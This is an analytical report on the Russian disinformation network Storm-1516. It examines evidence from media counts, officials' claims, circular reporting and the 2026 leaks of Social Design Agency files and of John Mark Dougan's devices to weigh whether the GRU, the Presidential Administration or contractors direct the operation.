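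In the first quarter of 2026 the operation produced stories at twice the rate of a year earlier. By late March and early April a new story appeared almost every day. Several dozen of them were about Hungary, where Viktor Orbán was about to lose an election, and more than 25 were about Armenia, which was due to vote in June.

A rough comparison with VIGINUM's study supports the finding that output had grown. VIGINUM counted 77 operations up to March 2025, or about four a month. If Bloomberg counted the same way, the remaining stories in its total would average about eight a month after that. The two probably did not use identical rules.

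NewsGuard's count differs much more. It found only 24 false claims from Storm-1516 in all of 2025, Euromaidan Press reports, because it tracks only claims it can prove false. That was still more than the 15 it found from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik combined. Five of the Storm-1516 claims, all from November, spread through 11,900 articles and posts and received 43 million views.

The Ukrainian Week reports that Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos made for the network in the first quarter of 2026. That is over ten a day, which is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's peak of about one story a day. The operators may have made many videos for each story, or Microsoft may have also counted other groups' videos. The Ukrainian Week also says that over 40% of the narratives in these videos were aimed at Ukraine and about a third at elections. Bloomberg gives those figures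 for the 190 stories in its own data, so the magazine may have mixed up the two datasets.

### The Johnny Midnight account

An X account called Johnny Midnight, with more than 630,000 followers, had posted almost 60 of the stories, more than any other account and nearly a third of Bloomberg's total. Since February 2024 it has had the blue tick that X gives to paying users, which makes its posts more visible.

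X banned the account after Bloomberg asked about it, then restored it a week later without comment. While Bloomberg was investigating, X removed only about 20 of the accounts that often spread the stories, according to the podcast summary. Fewer than 20% of the posts Bloomberg identified carried a community note, a correction that X users write.

Nobody has publicly identified the account's owner. X should have some record of who pays for the blue tick, and perhaps of where the user logs in. These records could show whether one person runs the account and whether that person is in Russia, but probably not who pays the owner to post Storm-1516's stories, since that money need not pass through X.

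### Why the count cannot identify the sponsor

The count is good evidence of what the operation produces, how much it produces and which countries it targets. But it is very weak evidence of who is in charge, because any of the likely Russian sponsors would want much the same stories.

The GRU and the Presidential Administration both have an obvious interest in reducing support for Ukraine, so that motive doesn't show which of them is responsible. Nor does an interest in elections. In June, *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) described a separate Russian plan called Project 2026. According to *Bloomberg*, Zaikova's article for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, the plan belonged to the Social Design Agency, the Presidential Administration's contractor, and included imitation encyclopedias about Armenian politics. So at least two Russian groups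 were working on Armenia in the same year, and a false story about its prime minister could have suited either group's sponsor.

The doubling of output also has several possible explanations. A GRU officer might have approved a larger budget. But AI video had become cheaper and more convincing, and Hungary and Armenia were both holding elections that mattered to Russia. A contractor paid per story would have had good reason to produce more, whoever was paying.

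If stories were put on the list partly because of their pro-Kremlin message, the list will be pro-Kremlin by construction and can't be used to show that the Kremlin is responsible. The list could also include other people's work, because the accounts that spread Storm-1516's stories sometimes promote other Russian material. In *Storm-1516 influencer network routinely promotes Russian drones to the Western audience*, gnidaproject could not tell whether a single organisation directs all of this activity or whether someone who runs part of the network takes work from several clients.

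A NATO report on attributing Russian information influence warns of the "structural limits" of open sources and partial platform data, and recommends giving analysts secure access to proprietary and classified material. It also proposes standard terms for a state's role, such as "state-encouraged", "state-shaped" and "state-coordinated". The strongest of these would be hard to justify for Storm-1516 from public posts alone, and none of them identifies the agency involved.

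### Who the officials said was in charge

By 2026 the United States was providing less official information about Storm-1516. According to the podcast summary, the government had dismantled the units at the FBI, the State Department and the intelligence agencies that worked against foreign disinformation. Bloomberg relied largely on European and Ukrainian officials for its account of who runs the operation.

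Western officials told Bloomberg they believed that the GRU backs Storm-1516. Meduza does not say how many officials there were, which countries they came from, or what they had seen. It attributes the more specific claims about Unit 29155 to Ukrainian intelligence alone, whereas the podcast summary says both Western and Ukrainian intelligence tied the operation to the unit. If Meduza's version is right, Ukraine's claim about the unit had less support from other countries than the podcast summary implies.

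Ukrainian intelligence said that Unit 29155, under Oleg Kushnir, had paid for the group's servers and AI tools. This closely resembles what the US Treasury had said 16 months earlier about GRU money and an AI server, though the Treasury had not named the unit.

The claim is much more important if the AI tools produced the network's videos, because the videos are the core of Storm-1516 and the earlier evidence of GRU money mostly concerned websites. The Ukrainian Week says that they did. Meduza says that the group used the tools to produce fake news, which could mean just the articles on Dougan's websites.

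Neither summary gives a date for the payments. If they were made in 2024, they were probably for the server the Treasury had already described, but payments in 2026 would be new evidence that the GRU was still funding the operation after Dougan had apparently stopped running its websites. Without a date, it is also unclear whether Kushnir commanded the unit when it paid or took over later and had nothing to do with the decision.

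The two summaries differ on the role of Khoroshenky, the alleged GRU officer. Meduza writes that he coordinates Storm-1516, while The Ukrainian Week writes that he coordinated between Storm-1516 and Ember Bear, the hackers of Unit 29155.

The Ukrainian Week's version is somewhat more likely to match what Bloomberg wrote, because someone shortening a long article could easily drop the hackers from the sentence but would be unlikely to add them by accident. But the magazine is careless elsewhere, saying that hackers linked to the GRU created Doppelganger's copies of newspapers, when much better evidence points to contractors of the Presidential Administration.

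The two versions describe different jobs. If Khoroshenky coordinates Storm-1516, he may be organising its day-to-day work. If he coordinates between Storm-1516 and the hackers, he is a go-between, and someone else could be running the operation. Neither version shows that he has the final say over Storm-1516's stories.

The version with the hackers would still fill a gap, because studies of the websites and accounts had found no direct technical link to Unit 29155. It is also plausible because the hackers have spread disinformation themselves. But neither summary describes what the hackers did for Storm-1516. They might have set up servers, supplied stolen documents to imitate, or only exchanged reports.

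Two European intelligence officials told Bloomberg that Sergei Kiriyenko, the first deputy head of the Presidential Administration, directs Russia's global information war against the West. American prosecutors had named him in September 2024 as the official in charge of Doppelganger.

The officials' statement is about Russian influence work in general. It would be true whether Kiriyenko chooses the themes and leaves the GRU to run Storm-1516, or has to approve its larger campaigns. The podcast summary says more specifically that he oversees Storm-1516 at the Kremlin, which would weaken the case that the GRU has the final say.

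Bloomberg's account also includes people outside the GRU. According to Meduza, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Prigozhin founded, may produce some of the content, and Aleksandr Dugin is believed to have coordinated the spread of the stories. Dugin and Khoroshenky could both have coordinating roles, since Dugin founded the think tank where Khoroshenky was deputy director. But these claims make it harder to describe Storm-1516 as simply a GRU unit's project.

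The Ukrainian Week reports that Russia gave Dougan a state medal in December 2025, ostensibly for his part in "the information war". The medal is good evidence that the Russian state approved of his work, but any of several agencies could have recommended him for it.

### What Ukraine knows and what it wants

The most specific claims come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. That is a reason for caution, but Ukraine is also better placed than most countries to know who is behind the network.

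Unit 29155's hackers attacked Ukrainian government systems in 2022, so Ukrainian investigators have had years to study them. The Insider, whose reporters obtained the hackers' internal messages, calls their security practices "jaw-droppingly sloppy", so Ukrainian intelligence may have gained access to the group's records too.

Ukraine also has clear reasons to want Western readers to believe the claims. One story in Bloomberg's collection was that Zelensky had bought his mother a $3.2 million apartment in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. Schemes' *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* found that one post of the story by a former British parliamentary candidate had about two million views and was still online. People are less likely to believe such a story if they know it came from a unit accused of poisoning people in Britain. The accusation could also encourage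 other governments to impose sanctions.

Ukraine has a motive to blame the Russian state, and probably a slightly stronger one to blame its most notorious unit. It gains much less from saying that Kushnir is the commander or that Khoroshenky dealt with the hackers. Such details are also riskier to invent, because Ukraine depends on Western services for intelligence, and those services may know the truth. The details are therefore some evidence that Ukraine had real information, but not strong evidence, because Khoroshenky's name had been public since 2024 and the claim about the server since the end of that year.

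Meduza and The Ukrainian Week attribute the claims only to "Ukrainian intelligence". Several Ukrainian services could have made them, including military intelligence (HUR) and the Security Service (SBU). These services have different sources, so it would help to know which one it was.

The Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD), part of Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, tracks Russian influence operations and warns the public about them. Neither summary mentions the CCD, so there is no good reason to credit it with the claims about Kushnir, Khoroshenky or the servers. A CCD report repeating Bloomberg's findings would add to the evidence only if it also included material of its own, such as an invoice or a message.

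The CCD counted 191 Russian information operations, with at least 84.5 million views, according to Odessa Journal. That total covers all Russian operations since the beginning of 2025. Its similarity to Bloomberg's total of more than 190 is a coincidence and does not confirm Bloomberg's figure, which counts the stories of one operation since August 2023.

The CCD also works closely with other governments. In June 2026, the CCD and the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published *Beyond the Battlefield*, an analysis of Russian efforts to keep Ukraine out of the EU. This kind of cooperation helps expose false stories, but it makes it harder to treat later European and Ukrainian statements as independent of each other.

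### How the claims compare with earlier ones

Most of what officials told Bloomberg was already public in some form. The main additions were names and a possible link to the hackers.

| Claim in April 2026 | Earlier public version | What April 2026 added | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dougan supports Storm-1516 | Linvill and Warren traced DC Weekly to him in December 2023 | Nothing about his role | Yes, from domain and server records |
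| Prigozhin's former employees take part | Microsoft, 2024 | Little | Partial: VIGINUM found joint work with his old network |
| The GRU backs Storm-1516 | The Washington Post reported GRU payments to Dougan in October 2024 | Western officials applied the claim to the whole operation | Partial: Hock describes payment records for Dougan's websites |
| Unit 29155 paid for servers and AI tools | The US Treasury said in December 2024 that GRU money helped to build an AI server | The unit's name, and possibly video tools | None published for the AI tools |
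| Oleg Kushnir leads Unit 29155 | Apparently none in connection with Storm-1516 | His name | None published |
| Khoroshenky has a coordinating role | VIGINUM repeated this accusation in May 2025, citing the Post's documents | Possibly his work with Ember Bear | VIGINUM checked his identity but could not confirm his role |
| Kiriyenko directs the wider information war | American prosecutors named him over Doppelganger in September 2024 | A broader claim, from two European officials | Partial: leaked messages suggest contact between his office and Storm-1516 |

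The claims with the best independent support are the least informative about the GRU, because anyone can look up an old domain record but only a few people can see a payment by an intelligence unit.

### Circular reporting

Circular reporting happens when several sources repeat one piece of information and readers mistake the repetition for confirmation. It is a familiar problem in intelligence work because agencies share reports and often hide their sources. Two governments can each tell a third that something is true without realising they both rely on the same informant.

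Suppose someone thinks it is equally likely that the GRU did or did not pay for a server. A source then reports that it did, and the source would be four times as likely to say so if it were true than if it were false. The odds are now four to one, or 80%. A second source that is just as good and has its own evidence would raise them to sixteen to one, or 94%, but one that only repeats the first would leave them at four to one. Someone who mistook five copies of the same report for five separate sources would be 99.9% sure when the evidence supports only 80%.

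Some of the copying about Storm-1516 is easy to trace, since VIGINUM drew on the Treasury as well as the Post. DFRLab notes that VIGINUM thought the American sanctions could indicate that the CGE was responsible for creating and spreading Storm-1516's content.

In September 2025, Recorded Future (2025) wrote that Dougan very likely operated the CopyCop websites with support from the CGE and the GRU. The company studies such websites itself, so it had its own grounds for naming Dougan. But website records do not show GRU support, so unless the company had a private source, it probably took that claim from the Post, the Treasury or VIGINUM.

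The EU's listing of Dougan relied partly on public accusations, and four months later Bloomberg reported the EU's view of him. This repetition of earlier claims did little harm in his case, because there is good separate evidence that he ran the websites.

Claims have also become stronger as people repeated them. VIGINUM's version of the accusation, that Khoroshenky had financed and coordinated Storm-1516 from the start, already went further than the Post's article. In July 2026 DFRLab credited that version to the Post. DFRLab added that VIGINUM could not confirm his direct involvement, but a reader would still think the newspaper had said more than it did.

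An article in Odessa Journal goes further, stating that VIGINUM "determined" that Unit 29155 directly coordinates Storm-1516. The SGDSN's 2025 report had said only that a Russian intelligence service "potentially" did so. The article is about the false story linking Macron to Epstein, so it could reflect something French officials said in 2026. But DFRLab was still describing VIGINUM's more cautious position that July, so a writer more likely dropped the "potentially".

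The identification of Khoroshenky has a similar history. Lyndell's description of Khoroshenky's cover job at the CGE links to the same conference programme that VIGINUM had used, so the two investigations agree about his job title partly because they share a source. The Insider had studied Unit 29155 for years and may have had other evidence that he belonged to it.

It is harder to tell whether Bloomberg's official sources were repeating earlier reports. The claim about Kiriyenko seems the least likely to have come from the Post's documents, because they concerned Dougan and the CGE. Two officials made the claim, though they could have worked for the same service or read the same report.

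The problem affects the claim about GRU backing most. By April 2026 any Western official who followed the subject would have known about the Post's article, the American sanctions and Germany's accusation. An official who said the GRU backs Storm-1516 might have been describing secret intelligence or just repeating the accepted view, and Meduza's summary gives no detail that would help tell which.

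Ukraine's claim about the servers is so close to the Treasury's that Ukraine could have simply repeated it and added the unit's name. If Ukraine had its own evidence, it could have shown this by giving a detail that was not already public, such as the amount, the date or the company that sold the equipment. The claim about Ember Bear is the most likely to be new information because nobody seems to have made it before, but it is also one of the claims whose wording is in doubt.

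The claims of 2024 and 2026 could rest on one collection of documents if the unnamed European service that supplied the Post also briefed Bloomberg's Western officials or shared its material with Kyiv. The service could even have been Ukrainian, in which case Ukraine would have been confirming its own earlier information.

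## What the leaks of 2026 add

Two leaks in 2026 exposed private messages from people involved in Russian influence operations. One came from the Social Design Agency (SDA), the Presidential Administration's contractor, and shows an official there sharing reports on Storm-1516's stories. The other came from Dougan's devices and includes receipts from Yury Khoroshevsky, the name the alleged GRU officer Khoroshenky used at the CGE.

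### The Social Design Agency files

Reporters from the news outlet Delfi Estonia obtained the SDA files and shared them with OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, and other media. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) described the files on 27 May in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*. Baker and Bengani count only 73 files, dated from May 2023 to April 2026, including project proposals and screenshots of chats and websites.

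The chats took place on VK Teams, a Russian workplace messaging system, and the screenshots show them from a single account, "Kristin Kiler". A user list in the leak assigns the account to Sofiya Zakharova of the Presidential Administration, and Shomrim's *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe* describes most of the documents as her correspondence. Officially she heads a department for communications technology, but in the chats she supervises foreign influence work and deals with its funding. After an earlier leak of SDA files in 2024, she wanted to know why the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, had kept notes of closed meetings, and whether he worked for a foreign intelligence service.

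In another conversation, she wrote, "We're waiting for the go-ahead from SVK." SVK are the initials of Sergei Kiriyenko, whom European officials had described to Bloomberg as the director of Russia's information war. The message suggests that he approves some of the projects, but Laine and colleagues do not connect it to Storm-1516.

The files are probably genuine. One is a report on an operation in September 2025, when men left severed pig heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. It includes previously unpublished photographs of the heads, taken before the men distributed them. A forger could have written the text from news reports but would have struggled to get those pictures. Neither the SDA nor the Administration responded to Laine and colleagues. Germany's domestic intelligence service said it knew of the leak and was still assessing it, according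 to osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*.

It is harder to tell whose work the files describe, because many have no named author and an operation could have originated with the SDA, the Administration or someone else. The contractors also had reason to exaggerate. In *Projects 2026*, a translation of one planning file, the exiled Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky warns that the file's figures are the agency's own and that nobody has verified them.

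### Storm-1516's stories in Zakharova's chats

The most important chats for Storm-1516 are between Zakharova and an unidentified person who used the name of Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations. According to gnidaproject, she shared two reports with this person. One covered the spread of a false story that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had bought a mansion in Marseille. The other covered a campaign about "Zelenskyy corruption", apparently the story that he had bought his mother an apartment in Dubai's Burj Khalifa.

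According to the leaked files, the Marseille story got more than 10 million views and the Dubai one more than 86 million. The files also list the fact-checks that debunked the stories.

gnidaproject had already attributed both stories to Storm-1516, and Bloomberg had included the Dubai apartment in its own collection. gnidaproject says that the Storm-1516 team "certainly" wrote the reports. That is a little too strong, but there is a good argument for it. The reports mention 17 to 19 "counterparties" who spread the stories. An outsider could count the accounts that posted a story, but would be unlikely to know which of them had an arrangement with the operators.

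The SDA is the other obvious candidate. Schemes tied the Dubai story to the agency using leaked records from resources associated with it. But the planning file that Khodorkovsky translated lists eight SDA projects for 2026, and none resembles Storm-1516. They include a fake think tank, imitation encyclopedias, a system for tracking French opposition figures, and daily video clips about French news. Storm-1516 was producing a new story almost every day that spring, so if the SDA ran it, its absence from the list would be odd unless a separate budget paid for it.

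The SDA may also have taken credit for other people's work. In an October 2026 article about Doppelganger, Lyndell describes an SDA folder titled "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group" that the agency prepared for the Presidential Administration. The folder contained posts about Zelensky's supposed yachts and attempts to debunk the story. Lyndell therefore credits the yacht story to Doppelganger, although other researchers attribute it to Storm-1516.

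The SDA may have helped to spread the yacht story, or it may have presented someone else's success to an important client. The same folder covered the Stars of David that appeared on Paris buildings in 2023. The Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, cited a source in the Administration who said that GRU agents had organised that operation. VIGINUM found that bots associated with the SDA were among the main channels that spread photographs of the stars. So the folder apparently included work that the SDA had only amplified.

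The reports on the Marseille and Dubai stories are therefore better evidence about the Presidential Administration than about the SDA. gnidaproject concludes that Storm-1516's activities are at least coordinated with Zakharova. This seems right if the operators wrote the reports, because someone had to give her internal information about the "counterparties". But none of the published messages shows her choosing a Storm-1516 story, paying for it or stopping it.

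### Is "Edward Bernays" from the GRU?

gnidaproject considers it "highly likely" that "Bernays" has a connection to the GRU. Its argument has four steps:

1. "Bernays" discussed sabotage with Zakharova as an insider. When Deutsche Welle reported arrests over the blocked exhaust pipes of hundreds of German cars, "Bernays" sent her the article and remarked that it was about "us".
2. The Dossier Center had reported that GRU agents organised the Stars of David operation in Paris, and that a group of GRU officers under Denis Smolyaninov organised other stunts meant to attract media coverage.
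3. Later reports identified Smolyaninov as the head of a department in the GRU's Special Activities Service, which had absorbed Unit 29155.
4. "Bernays" therefore probably represents the GRU and uses the chats to agree sabotage plans with the Administration.

The fourth step is an inference from similarity. The GRU organised some operations like those "Bernays" discussed, so gnidaproject assumes that it was behind those too. Neither the published messages nor the user list names an employer for "Bernays", though the list does identify Zakharova and at least one of her colleagues.

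A Serbian court convicted three men over the pig heads and found that "structures of the intelligence service of the Russian Federation" had directed them. This finding gives the inference some support because it makes it less likely that the SDA organised everything by itself, but the court's phrase could refer to the GRU, the SVR or the FSB.

Other evidence counts against a GRU connection. "Bernays" had an account on a messaging system that gnidaproject itself thinks probably served the Presidential Administration's whole foreign propaganda apparatus. A contractor would be at least as likely as a military intelligence officer to have one. Khodorkovsky, in *Who Put Pig Heads Outside Paris Mosques?*, reads the report on the pig heads as the SDA claiming credit for the operation. A leaked strategy paper from May 2023 also contains a boast about a "special contingent permanently residing abroad"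 that could take part in protests, so the Administration's contractors may have had their own people for such operations. On this evidence, a connection between "Bernays" and the GRU is more likely than not, but "highly likely" overstates it.

The published messages also do not show that "Bernays" ran Storm-1516. According to gnidaproject, Zakharova sent "Bernays" the reports on the Marseille and Dubai stories. The person in charge of Storm-1516 would hardly need an official in the Administration to explain how its stories had performed. "Bernays" might have been responsible for sabotage and received the reports as examples, or wanted help with something similar.

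A document about Norway provides a better link. In 2025 "Bernays" sent out a specification for a campaign against the Internet Governance Forum, a conference that Norway was hosting near Oslo that June. Russia had wanted to host it. The aim was to "provoke a political scandal" and damage Norway's reputation. The proposed stories were that the organisers had excluded delegates from developing countries for fear of illegal migration, and that the town could not accommodate all the visitors.

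Storm-1516 did attack the forum that month, but with a different story, about an environmental disaster in a nearby river. The forum was an unusual target, so the specification and the campaign were probably connected. The story might have changed because Storm-1516's team received the specification and had a better idea, or because the Administration had asked several groups for proposals. If "Bernays" was a GRU officer, the specification would be the best published evidence of the GRU proposing work that Storm-1516 then did. But it would also show the GRU discussing its proposal with the Presidential Administration.

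gnidaproject itself stops short of saying that the GRU controls the operation. It writes that a GRU connection for "Bernays" would further confirm that Storm-1516 coordinates with the GRU, but that the agency's exact role would remain unclear.

### The hack of Dougan's devices

Hackers published data from Dougan's computers on 10 November 2026. The Insider and CORRECTIV, a German investigative outlet, had seen it in advance. Bernhard (2026) explains in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* that an anonymous source provided the data as a reconstruction of Dougan's desktop, with chats, emails, documents, photographs and browser data, and said it was incomplete. CORRECTIV checked samples, compared them with other data where it could, and found a person who confirmed sending Dougan one of the emails.

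Dougan then confirmed to NewsGuard that the leak was authentic, according to *Dougan-Leak* (Wannenmacher, 2026). His confirmation does not establish that every file is genuine, and the hackers could have left things out. It still makes the leak much easier to trust than the documents a European intelligence service gave to The Washington Post, which Dougan had called fabrications.

#### Money from the think tank

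Bernhard traces Dougan's work for the CGE to 2021, when the think tank was planning a new foundation and wanted him to handle its website and video streams. The receipts begin in 2022. Khoroshevsky announced a transfer on 24 August that year and soon sent a receipt for 108,000 rubles "for August and the equipment", according to Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV* (2026), a detailed summary of Bernhard's article. Faktenfackel converts this to about €1,500. The wording suggests a monthly payment plus reimbursement for expenses.

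Hock reports that the receipts continue into 2023 and were for running the fake websites. The Post's article had given neither a purpose nor an amount.

The sums were small for an operation of Storm-1516's size. In 2025 Dougan complained that his budget was about $3,000 a month. The South African outlet that ran a sponsored Storm-1516 story had received about €620 for it. At that price, his monthly budget would have bought only four or five articles, with nothing left for servers or actors. Either the rest of Storm-1516 had other sources of money, or the CGE paid for it through someone else.

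The receipts strongly support the claim that the CGE funded Dougan. The claim that the GRU funded him still depends on the earlier identification of Khoroshevsky as a member of Unit 29155. Lyndell presents that membership as a fact, but the hack does not confirm it.

Some of the money that passed between them may have been for currency trades rather than wages for propaganda work. Lyndell describes Dougan as "a miniature cryptocurrency exchange for the GRU". A currency trade would not, however, explain a receipt for August and equipment.

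#### Requests from the GRU and the FSB

The clearest example of tasking in the messages is from 19 May 2022, when Khoroshevsky asked Dougan to use his Telegram channel to post two links about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia. One led to the channel of Tim Kirby, the pro-Russian commentator whose website Dougan hosted, and the other to a channel with fewer than 1,000 subscribers. Dougan posted them immediately. The favour was small and came 15 months before the first known Storm-1516 story.

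Dougan also reported results to his handler. Raw Story's *Hacked chats show Kremlin-linked defector bragging Gabbard 'confirmed' his biolabs claims* (2026) describes a message in which he boasted that Tulsi Gabbard, the former US director of national intelligence, had "confirmed" his claims about laboratories in Ukraine. Like the request of May 2022, the message shows close contact over a story that Russia was promoting through many channels, but is not evidence about Storm-1516's staged videos.

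In November 2024, a contact saved on Dougan's phone as "Vlad FSB" suggested that they could propose working on other countries, and named Germany, France, Poland and Britain. He said that Germany would soon hold an election and that it was possible to "help pro-Russian forces". According to Faktenfackel, The Insider identifies him as Vladislav Yevsyukov, an employee of the FSB, which is a separate agency from military intelligence.

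The timing is suggestive, because the operators registered the first of the fake websites for the German election on 19 November 2024. If Dougan helped build them, the FSB may have proposed a campaign that Germany later attributed to the CGE, which it said the GRU supported. But CORRECTIV found no specific trace of the German campaign in the data, and Dougan denies any part in it. He used a program to fill more than 40 websites with AI-written articles. These included sites posing as American local papers and sites in French, Ukrainian and Swahili, but none in German. CORRECTIV still thinks the German campaign resembles his work.

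The rest of the data fits what researchers had already worked out from domain records. In a presentation he prepared in November 2024, Dougan dated the launch of 181 websites to May of that year, when VIGINUM had found a surge of new domains. He also told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that he produced 43,000 articles a month, which Wannenmacher could not verify.

#### Dougan's reply and his disputes

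Dougan now admits to working for the CGE as an "adviser", although in 2024 he told the Post that he did not know its director, Korovin. He told CORRECTIV that he had received no money for running DC Weekly and had never accepted money from anyone named Yuri, but added that he would happily take money from the GRU if it wanted to offer him any. His denials do not rule out payments by the think tank or in another person's name, and they do not explain Khoroshevsky's receipts.

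Dougan's messages also contain disputes with his superiors, which could in principle show who had power over him. In March 2026, he was so angry about Russia's blocking of Telegram that he threatened to start a public campaign against the internet regulator. Korovin, the head of the think tank, replied that it was not worth moving to Russia "just to end up in prison" and that they would discuss it when they met. Korovin was therefore the one restraining Dougan, and the argument was about Dougan's own politics. Neither CORRECTIV nor The Insider reports a message in which a GRU officer rejected one of Storm-1516's stories.

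Bernhard describes Dougan as still part of Korovin's team, which meets every few weeks. Lyndell describes him as broke and largely forgotten by 2026, trying to sell his services to security officials who had tired of him. Both could be accurate, since he could attend the meetings without having much influence.

### Three readings of the leaks

There are at least three plausible explanations of how Storm-1516 relates to the Russian state, and each predicts different documents.

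If the GRU runs the operation, its officers should be choosing the stories, approving the spending and receiving the results. Any summaries the Presidential Administration gets should come from the GRU.

If the Administration directs Storm-1516 and the GRU pays or helps, plans and results should pass through officials such as Zakharova. GRU officers would supply money, people or ideas and ask the Administration for approval.

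If contractors do the work for several state clients, the same people should appear in dealings with different agencies and be looking for new work. More than one organisation might also claim credit for the same story.

| Document | GRU runs it | Administration directs it, GRU pays or helps | Contractors serve several clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khoroshevsky's receipts, 2022 and 2023 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
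| Zakharova sharing reports on the Marseille and Dubai stories | Fits poorly | Fits well | Fits |
| The specification from "Bernays" for Norway, 2025 | Fits if "Bernays" is from the GRU | Fits well if "Bernays" is from the GRU | Fits |
| The message from "Vlad FSB", November 2024 | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Fits well |
| The yacht story in the SDA's folder | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits well |

The receipts are the best evidence of funding in either leak, but they do not help distinguish between the three explanations, because all three are consistent with a GRU officer paying Dougan.

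The new material gives the least support to control by the GRU, partly because of whose messages leaked. Dougan ran websites, so orders about the videos were never likely to be on his devices. They would be on the phones of the people who hired the actors and forged the documents, and no such phone has leaked. The GRU could also run Storm-1516 day to day and still have to report to Kiriyenko's office, in which case it would be normal for Zakharova to have the reports. Only the direction in which she passed them fits poorly, and that is a problem only if "Bernays" represented the GRU.

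Direction by the Administration is the best explanation for the SDA files, but the screenshots came from Zakharova's own account, so she would appear central to the work whether or not she was. A GRU officer's messages might make the GRU look just as central. The known chats show Zakharova receiving and passing on information about Storm-1516. Her authority over the SDA is much clearer, since she could demand explanations from its head, and an FBI agent testified in 2024 that the SDA worked under the Administration's "direction and control". There is no comparable evidence of control over the Storm-1516 team.

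The idea that Storm-1516 had several clients fits every document in the table, partly because almost any message between a contractor and an official would fit it. Each match is therefore weaker evidence. The best support comes from Dougan, who took money from a think tank, did favours for an alleged GRU officer and discussed new projects with an FSB employee. However, the FSB would naturally be interested in a former American policeman living in Moscow, and Lyndell describes him as an FSB informant as well as a go-between for the GRU. His dealings do not show that the people who made Storm-1516's videos also worked for several agencies.

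The later careers of Prigozhin's former employees make the idea more plausible. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, took over his network of propaganda agents abroad after his death, according to Forbidden Stories' *Sixty Russian agents identified*. At least 17 of the more than 60 agents deployed in 2024 had belonged to his network. If Microsoft and VIGINUM are right that others from his organisation joined Storm-1516, his former staff ended up working for different sponsors. Korovin's circle also included Alexei Kiristayev, who had worked for Prigozhin's media empire and helped Dougan with his residence application.

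Each explanation could also be true of a different period. The receipts are from 2022 and 2023, the FSB message is from late 2024, and the specification for Norway is from 2025. Khoroshevsky could have paid for Dougan's websites when they were central to Storm-1516, and the Presidential Administration could have taken a larger role as the operation grew and Dougan became less important. The leaks fit that sequence better than continuous control by the GRU, but neither leak contains a message about a handover.
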